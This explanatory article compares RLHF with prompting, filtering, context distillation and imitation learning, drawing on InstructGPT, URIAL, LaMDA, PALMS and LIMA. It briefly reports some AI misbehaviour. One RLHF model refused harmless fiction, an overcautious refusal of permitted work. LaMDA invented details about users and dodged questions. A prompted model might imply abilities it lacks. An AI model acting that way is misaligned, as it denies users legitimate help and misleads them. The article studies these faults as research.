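# What reinforcement learning from human feedback added to language models, compared with imitation learning and simpler fixes

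## The methods being compared and the claim in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. Researchers developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text, beginning with narrow tasks such as summarization. In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a family of general-purpose language models built with RLHF, and that November it released the chatbot ChatGPT.

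The new models were clearly easier to use than their predecessors. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement came from RLHF, because developers also had simpler methods and usually combined several of them. One question is what human comparisons add when a developer already has examples of good responses to train on. A separate question is what reinforcement learning adds beyond simpler ways of using the same comparisons.

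### Why a pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions

A pretrained model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the passages in the training data as probable as possible. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. This procedure treats a request like any other piece of text.

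OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, gives a well-known example. OpenAI gave GPT-3, its pretrained model from 2020, the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, since such a line could easily appear in a list of similar ones. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 guesses at the pattern as if the prompt were text on a random web page. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth.

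GPT-3 probably had the knowledge it needed for that reply. OpenAI described its training procedure as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It inferred this from the procedure's use of less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, and did not measure it directly. If the inference is right, the methods below differ mostly in how well they bring out existing abilities, and a method that needs little computing and data has a real chance of doing nearly as well as one that needs much more.

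### Five ways to change the behaviour

Prompting changes the text the model receives without changing the model. A developer might put a few questions and their answers before the user's question, so that the most probable continuation is another answer.

Filtering removes unwanted text from the training data before pretraining or from the model's outputs before a user sees them. It can keep a slur out of a reply, but it does little to make a model explain the moon landing when it would otherwise produce a list of requests.

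Imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training the model on example responses, which makes those responses more probable. The examples are usually demonstrations, written by people to show the model what to do. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now from text in which a request is always followed by a good answer.

Selection by a reward model uses a different kind of human data, comparisons in which a person judges one response to a prompt to be better than another. From many comparisons, the reward model learns to give any response a score that predicts human preference. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. This process does not change the language model's parameters.

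During RLHF training, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The first RLHF language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO), with a penalty for drifting far from the model's starting point.

In practice that starting point is normally an SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, trained GPT-3 on demonstrations first and then applied PPO. RLHF was therefore added to imitation learning, and a measured gap between the SFT and RLHF models includes the effects of both the comparisons and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling helps to separate these effects because it uses the comparisons without reinforcement learning.

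### The claim in dispute

The claim that RLHF added little comes from one of the people who developed it. Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong that January. Some people concerned with AI safety had argued that RLHF hastened the arrival of dangerous capabilities by making AI systems more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF had so far made little difference to what AI companies earned. Imitation learning "works nearly as well", he wrote, and other, cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought it increasingly certain that somebody would have developed it anyway. In a footnote added long afterwards, he still held that people overestimate RLHF's practical effect on how systems behave.

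Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano in the comments. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and Habryka wrote that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF" and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought a chatbot trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and Habryka said this was probably the crux of their disagreement.

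Christiano and Habryka used different baselines. Christiano's claim was about how much difference RLHF made compared with what would have happened if developers had used the next-best method instead. Habryka compared two products that OpenAI had released. His comparison addresses Christiano's claim only if little else changed between them, and Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had improved significantly in the meantime.

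Christiano's statement also makes separate claims about quality and revenue, and one could be true without the other. If imitation produced answers almost as good as RLHF's on ordinary requests, but offensive or bizarre answers somewhat more often, average quality would barely differ and tests of it could miss the problem. A large company might still refuse to launch the imitation model. One commenter under Christiano's essay guessed at roughly this pattern, with modest differences in producing good responses and bigger ones in avoiding bad responses, but called the guess "pretty uninformed".

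### Two meanings of "RLHF"

Part of the disagreement is about what "RLHF" means. In the narrow sense, it means reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, against a reward model trained on human comparisons. In the broad sense, it covers any training that uses human ratings of a model's outputs.

A method that OpenAI called FeedME counts as RLHF only in the broad sense. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers, the contractors who write and judge responses, gave the top rating. According to a commenter under Christiano's essay who cited OpenAI's index of models, OpenAI used FeedME for text-davinci-002 and PPO against a reward model for its successor, text-davinci-003. Both are therefore RLHF models in the broad sense, but only text-davinci-003 is one in the narrow sense.

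The commenters disagreed over whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning. The argument for is that the model produces responses, people in effect reward some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Repeated over several rounds, this pushes the model towards highly rated responses. The argument against is that if every sufficiently good response goes into one pool of training examples, the model is trained to match a typical member of the pool, not to do better. An algorithm that uses a graded score continues to reward small improvements. A second objection was that supervised fine-tuning does not identify which intermediate steps led to a good result. This matters less for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues set up training so that each episode has one prompt, one response and one reward.

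The choice of meaning changes what the evidence shows. Christiano called the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest. Under the narrow meaning, this supports him, since it suggests that a model can do without PPO and lose little. Under the broad meaning, it is barely relevant, because people had rated outputs for both models and neither shows what demonstrations alone would have achieved. Habryka's comparison of GPT-3 with ChatGPT combines the effects of demonstrations, ratings and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which of them accounts for the difference.

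OpenAI added to the confusion in its January 2022 announcement, which described RLHF as the core technique behind InstructGPT. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the deployed models with a "slightly different training method" that used the same human feedback. Customers who used "InstructGPT" that month were therefore not using exactly the model that the paper evaluated.

The terms are clearest if "RLHF" is kept for the narrow sense and "preference training" covers any training that learns from comparisons, with or without reinforcement learning. Under these definitions, FeedME counts as supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs.

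### Win rates and differences in score

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of win rates. A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer one model's response to another's, so 50% means they have no overall preference. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, reported that InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4%, plus or minus 2 points, against a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that they had trained on demonstrations alone.

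The usual way to turn a win rate into a distance is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a hidden score, r, and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects who wins. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the formula in this form:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

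The probability that B wins has the same denominator, with e^(r_B) as the numerator. Dividing A's probability by B's gives the odds that A wins, e^(r_A − r_B). The natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, is the difference in scores, r_A − r_B. Reward models likewise assume that the difference between the scores of two responses equals the log-odds that a labeler will prefer the first.

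For a win rate of 73.4%, the odds are 0.734 / 0.266, or 2.76 to 1, and the difference in scores is 1.02. Many comparisons of language models use the Elo scale from chess, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, the difference is 400 × log₁₀(2.76), or about 176 points. The margin of ±2 percentage points in the win rate gives a range of about 159 to 195 points.

The number of Elo points needed to raise a win rate by five percentage points depends on the starting win rate. Going from 50% to 55% takes 35 points, while going from 90% to 95% takes 130. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. For the same reason, a win rate is informative only if the opponent is known.

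The model also assumes that all competitors lie on a single line from worse to better, so that score differences add up. Figures from Ouyang and colleagues allow a rough check. They also trained a version of GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of public language-processing tasks phrased as instructions, which had a win rate of 29.8% against the same demonstration-trained baseline. From that figure and InstructGPT's 73.4%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN version about 87% of the time. In the direct comparison, it won 78% of the time, plus or minus 4 points. Different samples of prompts may account for some of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to prefer direct comparisons over scores chained through a third model.

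A win rate also depends partly on the judges. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so even a clearly better model would lose some comparisons. Each comparison also counts as one win, whether the losing response was slightly wordy or dangerously wrong.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

When a model trained with RLHF beats one trained by imitation, an experimenter can credit RLHF only if five other things were equal.

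- The base model. Both methods should start from the same pretrained model. A comparison of GPT-3 with ChatGPT fails here, because the later product had a stronger model underneath.

- The prompts. This applies to training and to testing. Ouyang and colleagues drew their main test prompts from customers who were already using early InstructGPT models, and they warned that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They therefore ran a second evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

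- The labelling budget. The InstructGPT training data contained demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. For each of the ranked prompts a labeler put between four and nine responses in order, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The RLHF model benefited from both sets and the imitation model only from the first, so its win does not show what the same money would have achieved if spent on more demonstrations. Counting examples does not settle the matter either, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Hours or wages are a better unit.

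- The computing, both in training and in use. Best-of-n sampling with n = 16 needs no further training of the language model, but it generates sixteen responses for every one that the user sees. RLHF pays most of its cost once, during training. Which of them is cheaper depends on how many questions the model will answer.

- The judges. The same people should assess both models under the same instructions, without knowing which model wrote which response. Ideally they are not the people whose preferences trained the reward model, since RLHF may have fitted the language model to their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with labelers who had produced none of the training data, and those labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

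## Prompts, filters and other fixes that need no preference training

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so the easiest way to get an answer from it is to supply text that an answer would naturally follow. A developer can also discard bad outputs or train the model briefly on a few dozen well-chosen examples. None of these fixes requires anyone to compare two responses, and the better they work, the less preference training can add.

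### Prompts that describe or show an assistant

An assistant prompt describes a helpful assistant, gives examples of it answering questions, or does both. The user's question goes at the end. Any examples also set the tone and length of the answer. A prompt with a handful of examples is called few-shot, and Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 with such a prompt as a baseline for InstructGPT.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested what a prompt alone could achieve. They placed the same 4,600-word prompt before every conversation. It consisted of fourteen invented exchanges between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it quickly, before anyone built the tests. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

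One test measured how often a model favoured the better of two responses to each of about 200 questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised accuracy and made it rise faster with model size. It also helped on the harmlessness questions, although none of the prompt's fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

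The results for toxic language were similar but are harder to interpret. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text. With it, toxicity tended to fall as models grew, though when the opening words were already toxic, large reductions appeared only in models with about 12 billion parameters or more. The prompted models also received an explicit request to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, while the unprompted models received only the opening words, so some of the reduction comes from that request rather than from the fourteen conversations.

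On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. Askell and colleagues thought the long prompt confused the smaller models.

They also paid contractors to talk to pairs of prompted models and choose the more helpful and honest reply, which gave about 6,000 comparisons. Against the 52-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 16% for the model with 200 million parameters, 25% for 800 million, 34% for 3 billion and 45% for 13 billion. All five had the same prompt, so the differences come from the models themselves. The experiment left out unprompted models because they would rarely have kept to a dialogue format, so it doesn't measure how much the prompt changed the win rate.

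The length of the prompt mattered little. A prompt with a single example conversation won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion, deficits of about 42 and 21 Elo points. The contractors may have missed finer differences because they had a reason to finish quickly. The researchers suspected this when the two largest models scored nearly the same.

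### Context distillation

The long prompt filled most of the 8,192 tokens that these models could process at once, leaving about 1,500 for the conversation. Context distillation removes the need for it by training the model to behave as if the prompt were present. If C is the prompt and X is any other text, the loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, which stays fixed, and p_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ. D_KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the text, it equals the sum over all possible next tokens v of

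p₀(v | C, earlier text) × log [ p₀(v | C, earlier text) / p_θ(v | earlier text) ]

The sum is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. As the loss falls, the new model's predictions without the prompt approach the original model's predictions with it.

Training the model directly on the words of the prompt would have a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list learns that texts tend to begin 1, 2, 3, which doesn't make it more likely to start a new text with 64. Similarly, a model trained on fourteen conversations learns to predict those conversations, but the developer wants it to continue from them.

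To distill the prompt, the researchers placed it before a mixture of ordinary pretraining text and questions from the website Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model, stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position and pooled the rest into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities, so the smaller models learned from a much larger one. On most tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, though contractors preferred the full prompt about 53% of the time.

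### A prompt against tuned models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared prompted pretrained models with tuned versions of the same models, which is the more relevant comparison here. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, begins with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Three example questions with answers follow, including one answer that politely declines to explain how to torture a friend. The answers greet the user, use a numbered list where that suits the question, and end with a friendly summary.

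The test set had 1,000 instructions, 800 ordinary and 200 harmful. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary ones from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives the averages across all six scores. The plain template only marks where the question ends and the answer begins.

| Pretrained model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Tuned versions |
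|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (SFT), 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The prompt closed most of the gap on the weakest of the three models, the small Llama-2, and more than closed it on the other two. Nearly all of the small Llama-2's remaining difference from its RLHF version was in safety, where the prompt scored 4.29 and RLHF scored a perfect 5.00. The other five scores averaged 4.34 with the prompt and 4.36 with RLHF. A longer prompt with eight examples raised safety to 4.97 but lowered the other five scores.

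The style of the examples mattered more than their relevance. The small Llama-2 averaged 3.18 with three plainly written examples, and 3.72 with examples retrieved from a collection of 800,000 to match each question as closely as possible. It averaged 4.33 with three fixed examples in the right style.

These results support Christiano's view that crude techniques can fix many obvious problems, but the scores bunch together near the top of the scale. Llama-2 with the prompt scored 4.74, compared with 4.75 for GPT-3.5 and 4.80 for GPT-4, yet Lin and colleagues found the open models clearly weaker than OpenAI's at coding, mathematics and science. They suggest that such tasks may still need tuning.

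Human judges saw even less difference between prompting and RLHF. On a sample of 100 instructions, they preferred the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 in 16.5% of cases and the RLHF version in 8.4%, and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the prompted model a win rate of 54%. Chance could explain a gap that small on 100 instructions, so the result is stronger evidence that the two were close than that the prompt was better.

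The RLHF version also lost points because it was too cautious. When asked for a twist in a murder mystery, it refused and suggested a scavenger hunt. This is a fault of one company's tuning, and the safety instructions that the researchers placed before the questions may have made it worse. Another developer's RLHF model might not have the same fault.

Another difficulty is that Lin and colleagues' prompt borrowed a style that preference training had helped to produce. They adapted its description of the assistant from Llama-2's RLHF version, and they wrote its example answers after observing that people liked how ChatGPT and GPT-4 structured theirs. Without those models, a developer could still have written a prompt, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021, but would have had to guess which style people would like.

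### How many token choices tuning changes

In the same paper, Lin and colleagues offered an explanation for the prompt's success. They had a tuned model write an answer by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 ranked the token chosen by its RLHF version first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. It ranked the chosen token lower at the remaining 7.8%. Many of these shifted tokens were openings such as "Thank", connecting words such as "However" and words that begin a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on names and facts. Their differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Two models tuned only by SFT had similarly low shares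 of shifted tokens, so this count does not distinguish the effect of RLHF from that of imitation learning.

These figures can make the two models seem more alike than they are, because the pretrained model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had already begun. Once an answer starts "I cannot help with", almost any language model will finish the refusal, and every later token will count as agreement even though the first few decided the outcome. A small share of changed tokens can therefore greatly change what the user receives. The finding still helps explain why prompts work, since a prompt can change the first few tokens as well as training can.

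### Filtering and ranking candidates

Another approach is to generate several responses and keep a good one. Google used this approach in LaMDA, a dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described the model in *LaMDA*, some months before ChatGPT came out.

Crowdworkers held thousands of conversations with the model. Others then marked each of its responses as safe or unsafe, and judged whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible response makes sense in context and does not contradict what came earlier. The procedure closely resembles selection by a reward model, but it is not preference training because the crowdworkers rated single responses.

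Google trained LaMDA to predict the ratings as ordinary text. After a response, the training data gave the name of a quality and then its rating, for instance "SENSIBLE 1". One model can therefore write a response and judge it. In use, LaMDA generates candidates, estimates how safe each one is and removes any that fall below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

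and the user receives the top one. Google also used these classifiers to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pretraining dialogues, and trained LaMDA to write responses like them. In a further stage, LaMDA learned to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator, by imitating crowdworkers who had used the same tools to correct its drafts.

Thoppilan and colleagues found improvements in quality, safety and groundedness (the share of factual responses that a known source supports) over the same pretrained model without this training. The comparison model also drew 16 candidates for each response but picked among them by probability and length, so the gains do not come merely from having more candidates. Sensibleness reached 92.3%, while a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70%. The researchers estimated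 that reaching 92.3% by pretraining alone might require a model several orders of magnitude larger. Groundedness reached 73.2%. Safety hardly improved with the size of the pretrained model but rose significantly with the new training, though it stayed well below the level of human writers.

A smaller experiment compared these methods with prompting. Google gave the pretrained model and LaMDA the same short prompts, one to play Mount Everest and teach facts about it, the other to recommend music. The pretrained model stayed in role in 85% of its messages as Everest and 84% as the music adviser, compared with 91% and 89% for LaMDA. But crowdworkers found only 18% and 31% of its messages helpful, compared with 65% and 57% for LaMDA. The prompt established the character but didn't make most of the answers correct and useful. LaMDA's access to search explains some of the gap in helpfulness, since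 a helpful message had to contain correct information.

LaMDA's gains therefore came from a combination of filtering, ranking, imitation and search. Google separated the search stage from the others but did not test filtering alone, so the results give only an upper limit on what filtering contributed.

Filtering can only return a response that the model wrote. If each candidate has an independent probability p of being acceptable, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)^16. Even with a perfect classifier, this is 44% when p is 5%, though it is almost zero when p is 50%. Filtering therefore helps with faults that appear in some of a model's responses but does little about faults that appear in nearly all of them.

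### Training on eighty examples

OpenAI tried a fix that changes the model itself but needs very little data. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, chose eight sensitive topics, such as terrorism, mental health and injustice, and wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each. They then prepared 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and science and 10 on topics the model had handled badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. Training GPT-3 on these answers is imitation learning with a very small dataset. For the largest model, two passes through the data in batches of four meant 40 parameter updates.

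The researchers tested GPT-3 models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. To find out whether any well-written text would do, they trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Their 40 test questions all concerned the sensitive topics, and 34 of them resembled nothing in the training set. An automated scorer rated the trained models' answers less toxic than the original models' answers, with the control models' answers in between. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, also judged the trained models' answers closer to the intended positions. The effect was greatest at 175 billion parameters, where the original model had been the most toxic.

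The largest model lost little ability as a result. Its score stayed within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, and within three points on the other six. Across all 18 tests, 12 scores fell and six rose.

Some of the prejudice changed form. When Solaiman and Dennison asked the trained models to describe groups of people, the top words were broadly more neutral, but new associations appeared, such as "Tomboy" for women. Some of the smaller models still linked Muslims with terrorism. The method also depends on somebody deciding which positions are right, and the researchers acknowledged that theirs reflected an American point of view.

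### Costs and remaining faults

Context distillation and training on the 80 examples change the model's parameters, so they add no computation to a reply. A prompt gives the model more text to process in every conversation. If the prompt is always the same, a server can process it once and reuse the result, as Lin and colleagues recommend for their three examples. This does not work when the examples are chosen separately for each question. Filtering takes the most computation because the model has to write every candidate reply in full, as in best-of-n sampling. In LaMDA, rating the candidates takes little more, because the model has already processed each one and needs only a few extra tokens to rate it. LaMDA's searches add further steps.

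Fine-tuning used little compute compared with pretraining. Google pretrained the largest LaMDA for 57.7 days on 1,024 chips and fine-tuned it for 36 hours on 64, which is about one six-hundredth of the chip time. Human labour accounts for more of the cost. Solaiman and Dennison described their process as relatively low-cost, whereas *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on conflicts of values in GPT-3, called it costly in labour, time and money. Both descriptions are fair. The process required only 80 answers, but each one needed an agreed position, an outline, a writer and a review, and a developer would have to repeat the work for every culture it wanted to serve.

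The remaining faults are mostly less obvious. Even after its extra training, LaMDA sometimes promised repeatedly to answer a question later, tried to end a conversation early or invented details about the user. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that most of the people they asked to provoke unsafe responses found only common problems, so the classifier had few examples of rare ones to learn from.

Prompts have a different weakness. Askell and colleagues expected that a prompt might only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training text. A model can sound like an honest assistant without accurate information about its own abilities, and might imply, for instance, that it can book a flight when it can't.

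## Imitation: training on demonstrations and on highly rated outputs

Solaiman and Dennison used imitation learning on a small scale when they adjusted GPT-3 with the eighty answers. Most developers who use the method collect many more examples, which makes it a direct alternative to RLHF. People can write the examples themselves or pick the best of those written by models.

### The supervised loss

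A training example consists of a prompt, x, and a response of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ. The loss is

L(θ) = −∑ₖ₌₁ⁿ log p_θ(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where p_θ is the model with parameters θ. Each term is small when the model gives the next token of the response a high probability and large when it gives that token a low one. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this response. Pretraining uses the same formula, except that here the sum usually leaves out the tokens of the prompt. The model therefore learns to answer requests and not to write them.

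Suppose the prompt is the earlier request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the labeler's answer begins "People went to the Moon". A pretrained model might assign these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Probability | Minus log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| went | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| to | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Moon | 0.50 | 0.69 |

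The total loss is 6.54, and "People" accounts for 60% of it, because the pretrained model gives a higher probability to another request at that point. The training algorithm computes how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. If the update raises the probability of "People" from 0.02 to 0.10 and changes nothing else, the loss falls by log 5, or 1.61, to 4.93. The algorithm repeats this for all the examples, often several times over. Tokens to which the model gave low probability get the largest corrections, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that pretrained and tuned models differ most near the start of an answer.

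### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends on how likely the model was to use the labeler's words, which is only a rough guide to whether it would have given a good answer. "Astronauts" would have been as good a first word as "People", but the update pushes down every alternative to "People", especially those to which the model gave the most probability. With many labelers, some will begin with "Astronauts", and the model will learn to divide the probability between the two. Even then, nothing in the formula penalizes a wrong date more than an unusual synonym.

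In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that as they fine-tuned a model, it got worse at predicting 2,000 unseen answers from Stack Exchange, while ChatGPT's ratings of the model's own answers rose. Worse predictions, measured as a higher loss, normally mean that a developer has trained for too long. The researchers stopped using the loss to decide when to end training, and instead chose a version of the model by hand using 50 prompts.

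This method can't make use of bad answers. A developer who knows that a model often invents references can show it answers without invented references, but can't show it an invented one and mark it as wrong. Reversing the sign of the loss for bad answers is risky because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and training can ruin the model by continuing to push it down. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on more stable reinforcement learning, points out that leaving out the bad answers avoids this failure, but training then keeps the model close to whatever source produced the examples. This limits how far the model can improve before the developer needs new examples.

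Labelers write the demonstrations, so a model that matched them perfectly would write like a typical labeler, mistakes included. A model can do somewhat better than that if the developer has it favour its most probable answers, since a mistake that only a few labelers make will be improbable in the trained model. But if no labeler can write a correct proof, the demonstrations will not contain one.

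Demonstrations can also cause problems when they contain facts the model hasn't learned. A labeler who looks up a date before writing it down trains the model to state a date whether or not it has learned the right one. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes research in which teaching a model new knowledge during supervised fine-tuning made it invent facts more often.

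### Selecting from the model's own outputs

FeedME avoids part of the labeler problem. Models write responses, labelers rate their overall quality from 1 to 7, and OpenAI adds the responses rated 7 to the demonstrations and trains on both with the ordinary supervised loss. Labelers now need to recognize an excellent answer, which is often easier than writing one. Quality is then limited by the best answers that the model sometimes produces and labelers can identify. If a model writes a top-rated answer 5% of the time, labelers read about twenty responses for each one kept, but training on those can make such answers common.

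Other developers replace the labelers with a reward model or an automatic checker and run several rounds, with the improved model writing the next batch of outputs. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on autonomous AI agents, calls these methods reinforced fine-tuning. It describes them as simple and fairly successful, but reports that they tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at generating text, especially on reasoning tasks.

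By its loss, FeedME is imitation, but the way it gathers its data resembles reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, set out the connection formally, building on older results from robotics. Let π(y) be the probability that the original model writes response y, and let R(y) be 1 if the labelers keep it and 0 if they don't. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the new model's expected reward:

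J(θ) = ∑ p_θ(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The samples come from the original model, however, so the next step multiplies and divides by π(y):

J(θ) = ∑ π(y) × [p_θ(y) / π(y)] × R(y)

This works as long as the original model could have written anything that the new one writes. For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. Substituting the ratio in square brackets for z gives

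J(θ) ≥ ∑ π(y) R(y) log p_θ(y) + a constant

The constant contains every term that does not depend on θ. Rejected responses have R(y) = 0, so they contribute nothing. The remaining term is the average log-probability of the kept responses, multiplied by the share of responses that the labelers kept. That average is the negative of the supervised loss, so lowering the loss on the kept responses raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

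The guarantee weakens as training proceeds. At the start the two models are the same, so the ratio is 1 and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Once the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to write some response, the ratio is 10 but 1 + log 10 is only 3.3.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequences with a machine that has two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, while the left gives 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. Someone who pulls each lever 100 times will see 50 successes on the left and 100 on the right. A model trained on the successes copies those proportions and pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time. It earns 5/6 on average, more than the 3/4 from pulling at random but less than the 1 from always choosing the right lever. Filtering removed the 50 failures on the left, which would have shown which lever to avoid.

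If each new model supplies the next batch of pulls, the odds in favour of the right lever keep doubling, to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1, and the average payoff rises to 0.90 and then 0.94. Several rounds of filtered imitation thus approach the result of reinforcement learning, though each round needs new samples and new verdicts.

The formal link does not settle whether FeedME should be called reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that ordinary training on demonstrations fits the same formula if every demonstration has a reward of 1, and such training is not usually called reinforcement learning. The practical differences are whether the model keeps generating new samples during training and whether training uses the model's failures.

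Qin and Springenberg also tried to close the gap with a small change, which gives more weight to the kept examples to which the model in training assigns a higher probability than the original model did. With the two levers, a model trained this way eventually always chooses the right one. On real problems the gain was smaller. They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. It scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for plain supervised training, a difference of three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the scores were 94.8% and 94.4%.

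Another possible problem is the loss itself. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p, so a token with probability 0.02, such as "People" in the example above, gets fifty times the weight it would have if training maximized p. *On the Generalization of SFT* treats this weighting as a badly designed hidden reward and multiplies each token's loss by its probability, which cancels the division. This change beat standard fine-tuning on several difficult tests, but *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found it unstable on other tasks.

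### LIMA and the style hypothesis

LIMA is the best-known attempt to show how little tuning a good assistant needs. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, made it by fine-tuning the pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. Of these examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote the answers for another 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks.

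LIMA used no reward model and no comparisons, but human judgements of quality still shaped its data. It took only the top answer to a Stack Exchange question, and only if users had given that answer a score of at least 10. It took Reddit stories from the most upvoted posts. User votes had therefore helped select more than half of the examples, which makes LIMA similar to FeedME, except that people wrote the highly rated outputs.

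A second group of the researchers wrote 230 test prompts, and another 70 came from Reddit. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. They preferred LIMA's response or called the two equal in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, OpenAI's RLHF model.

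These figures count every tie in LIMA's favour, so they are not win rates. Text-davinci-003 won 35% of its comparisons with LIMA outright, and LIMA won a larger share. If each tie counts as half a win, LIMA's win rate was between 50% and 65%.

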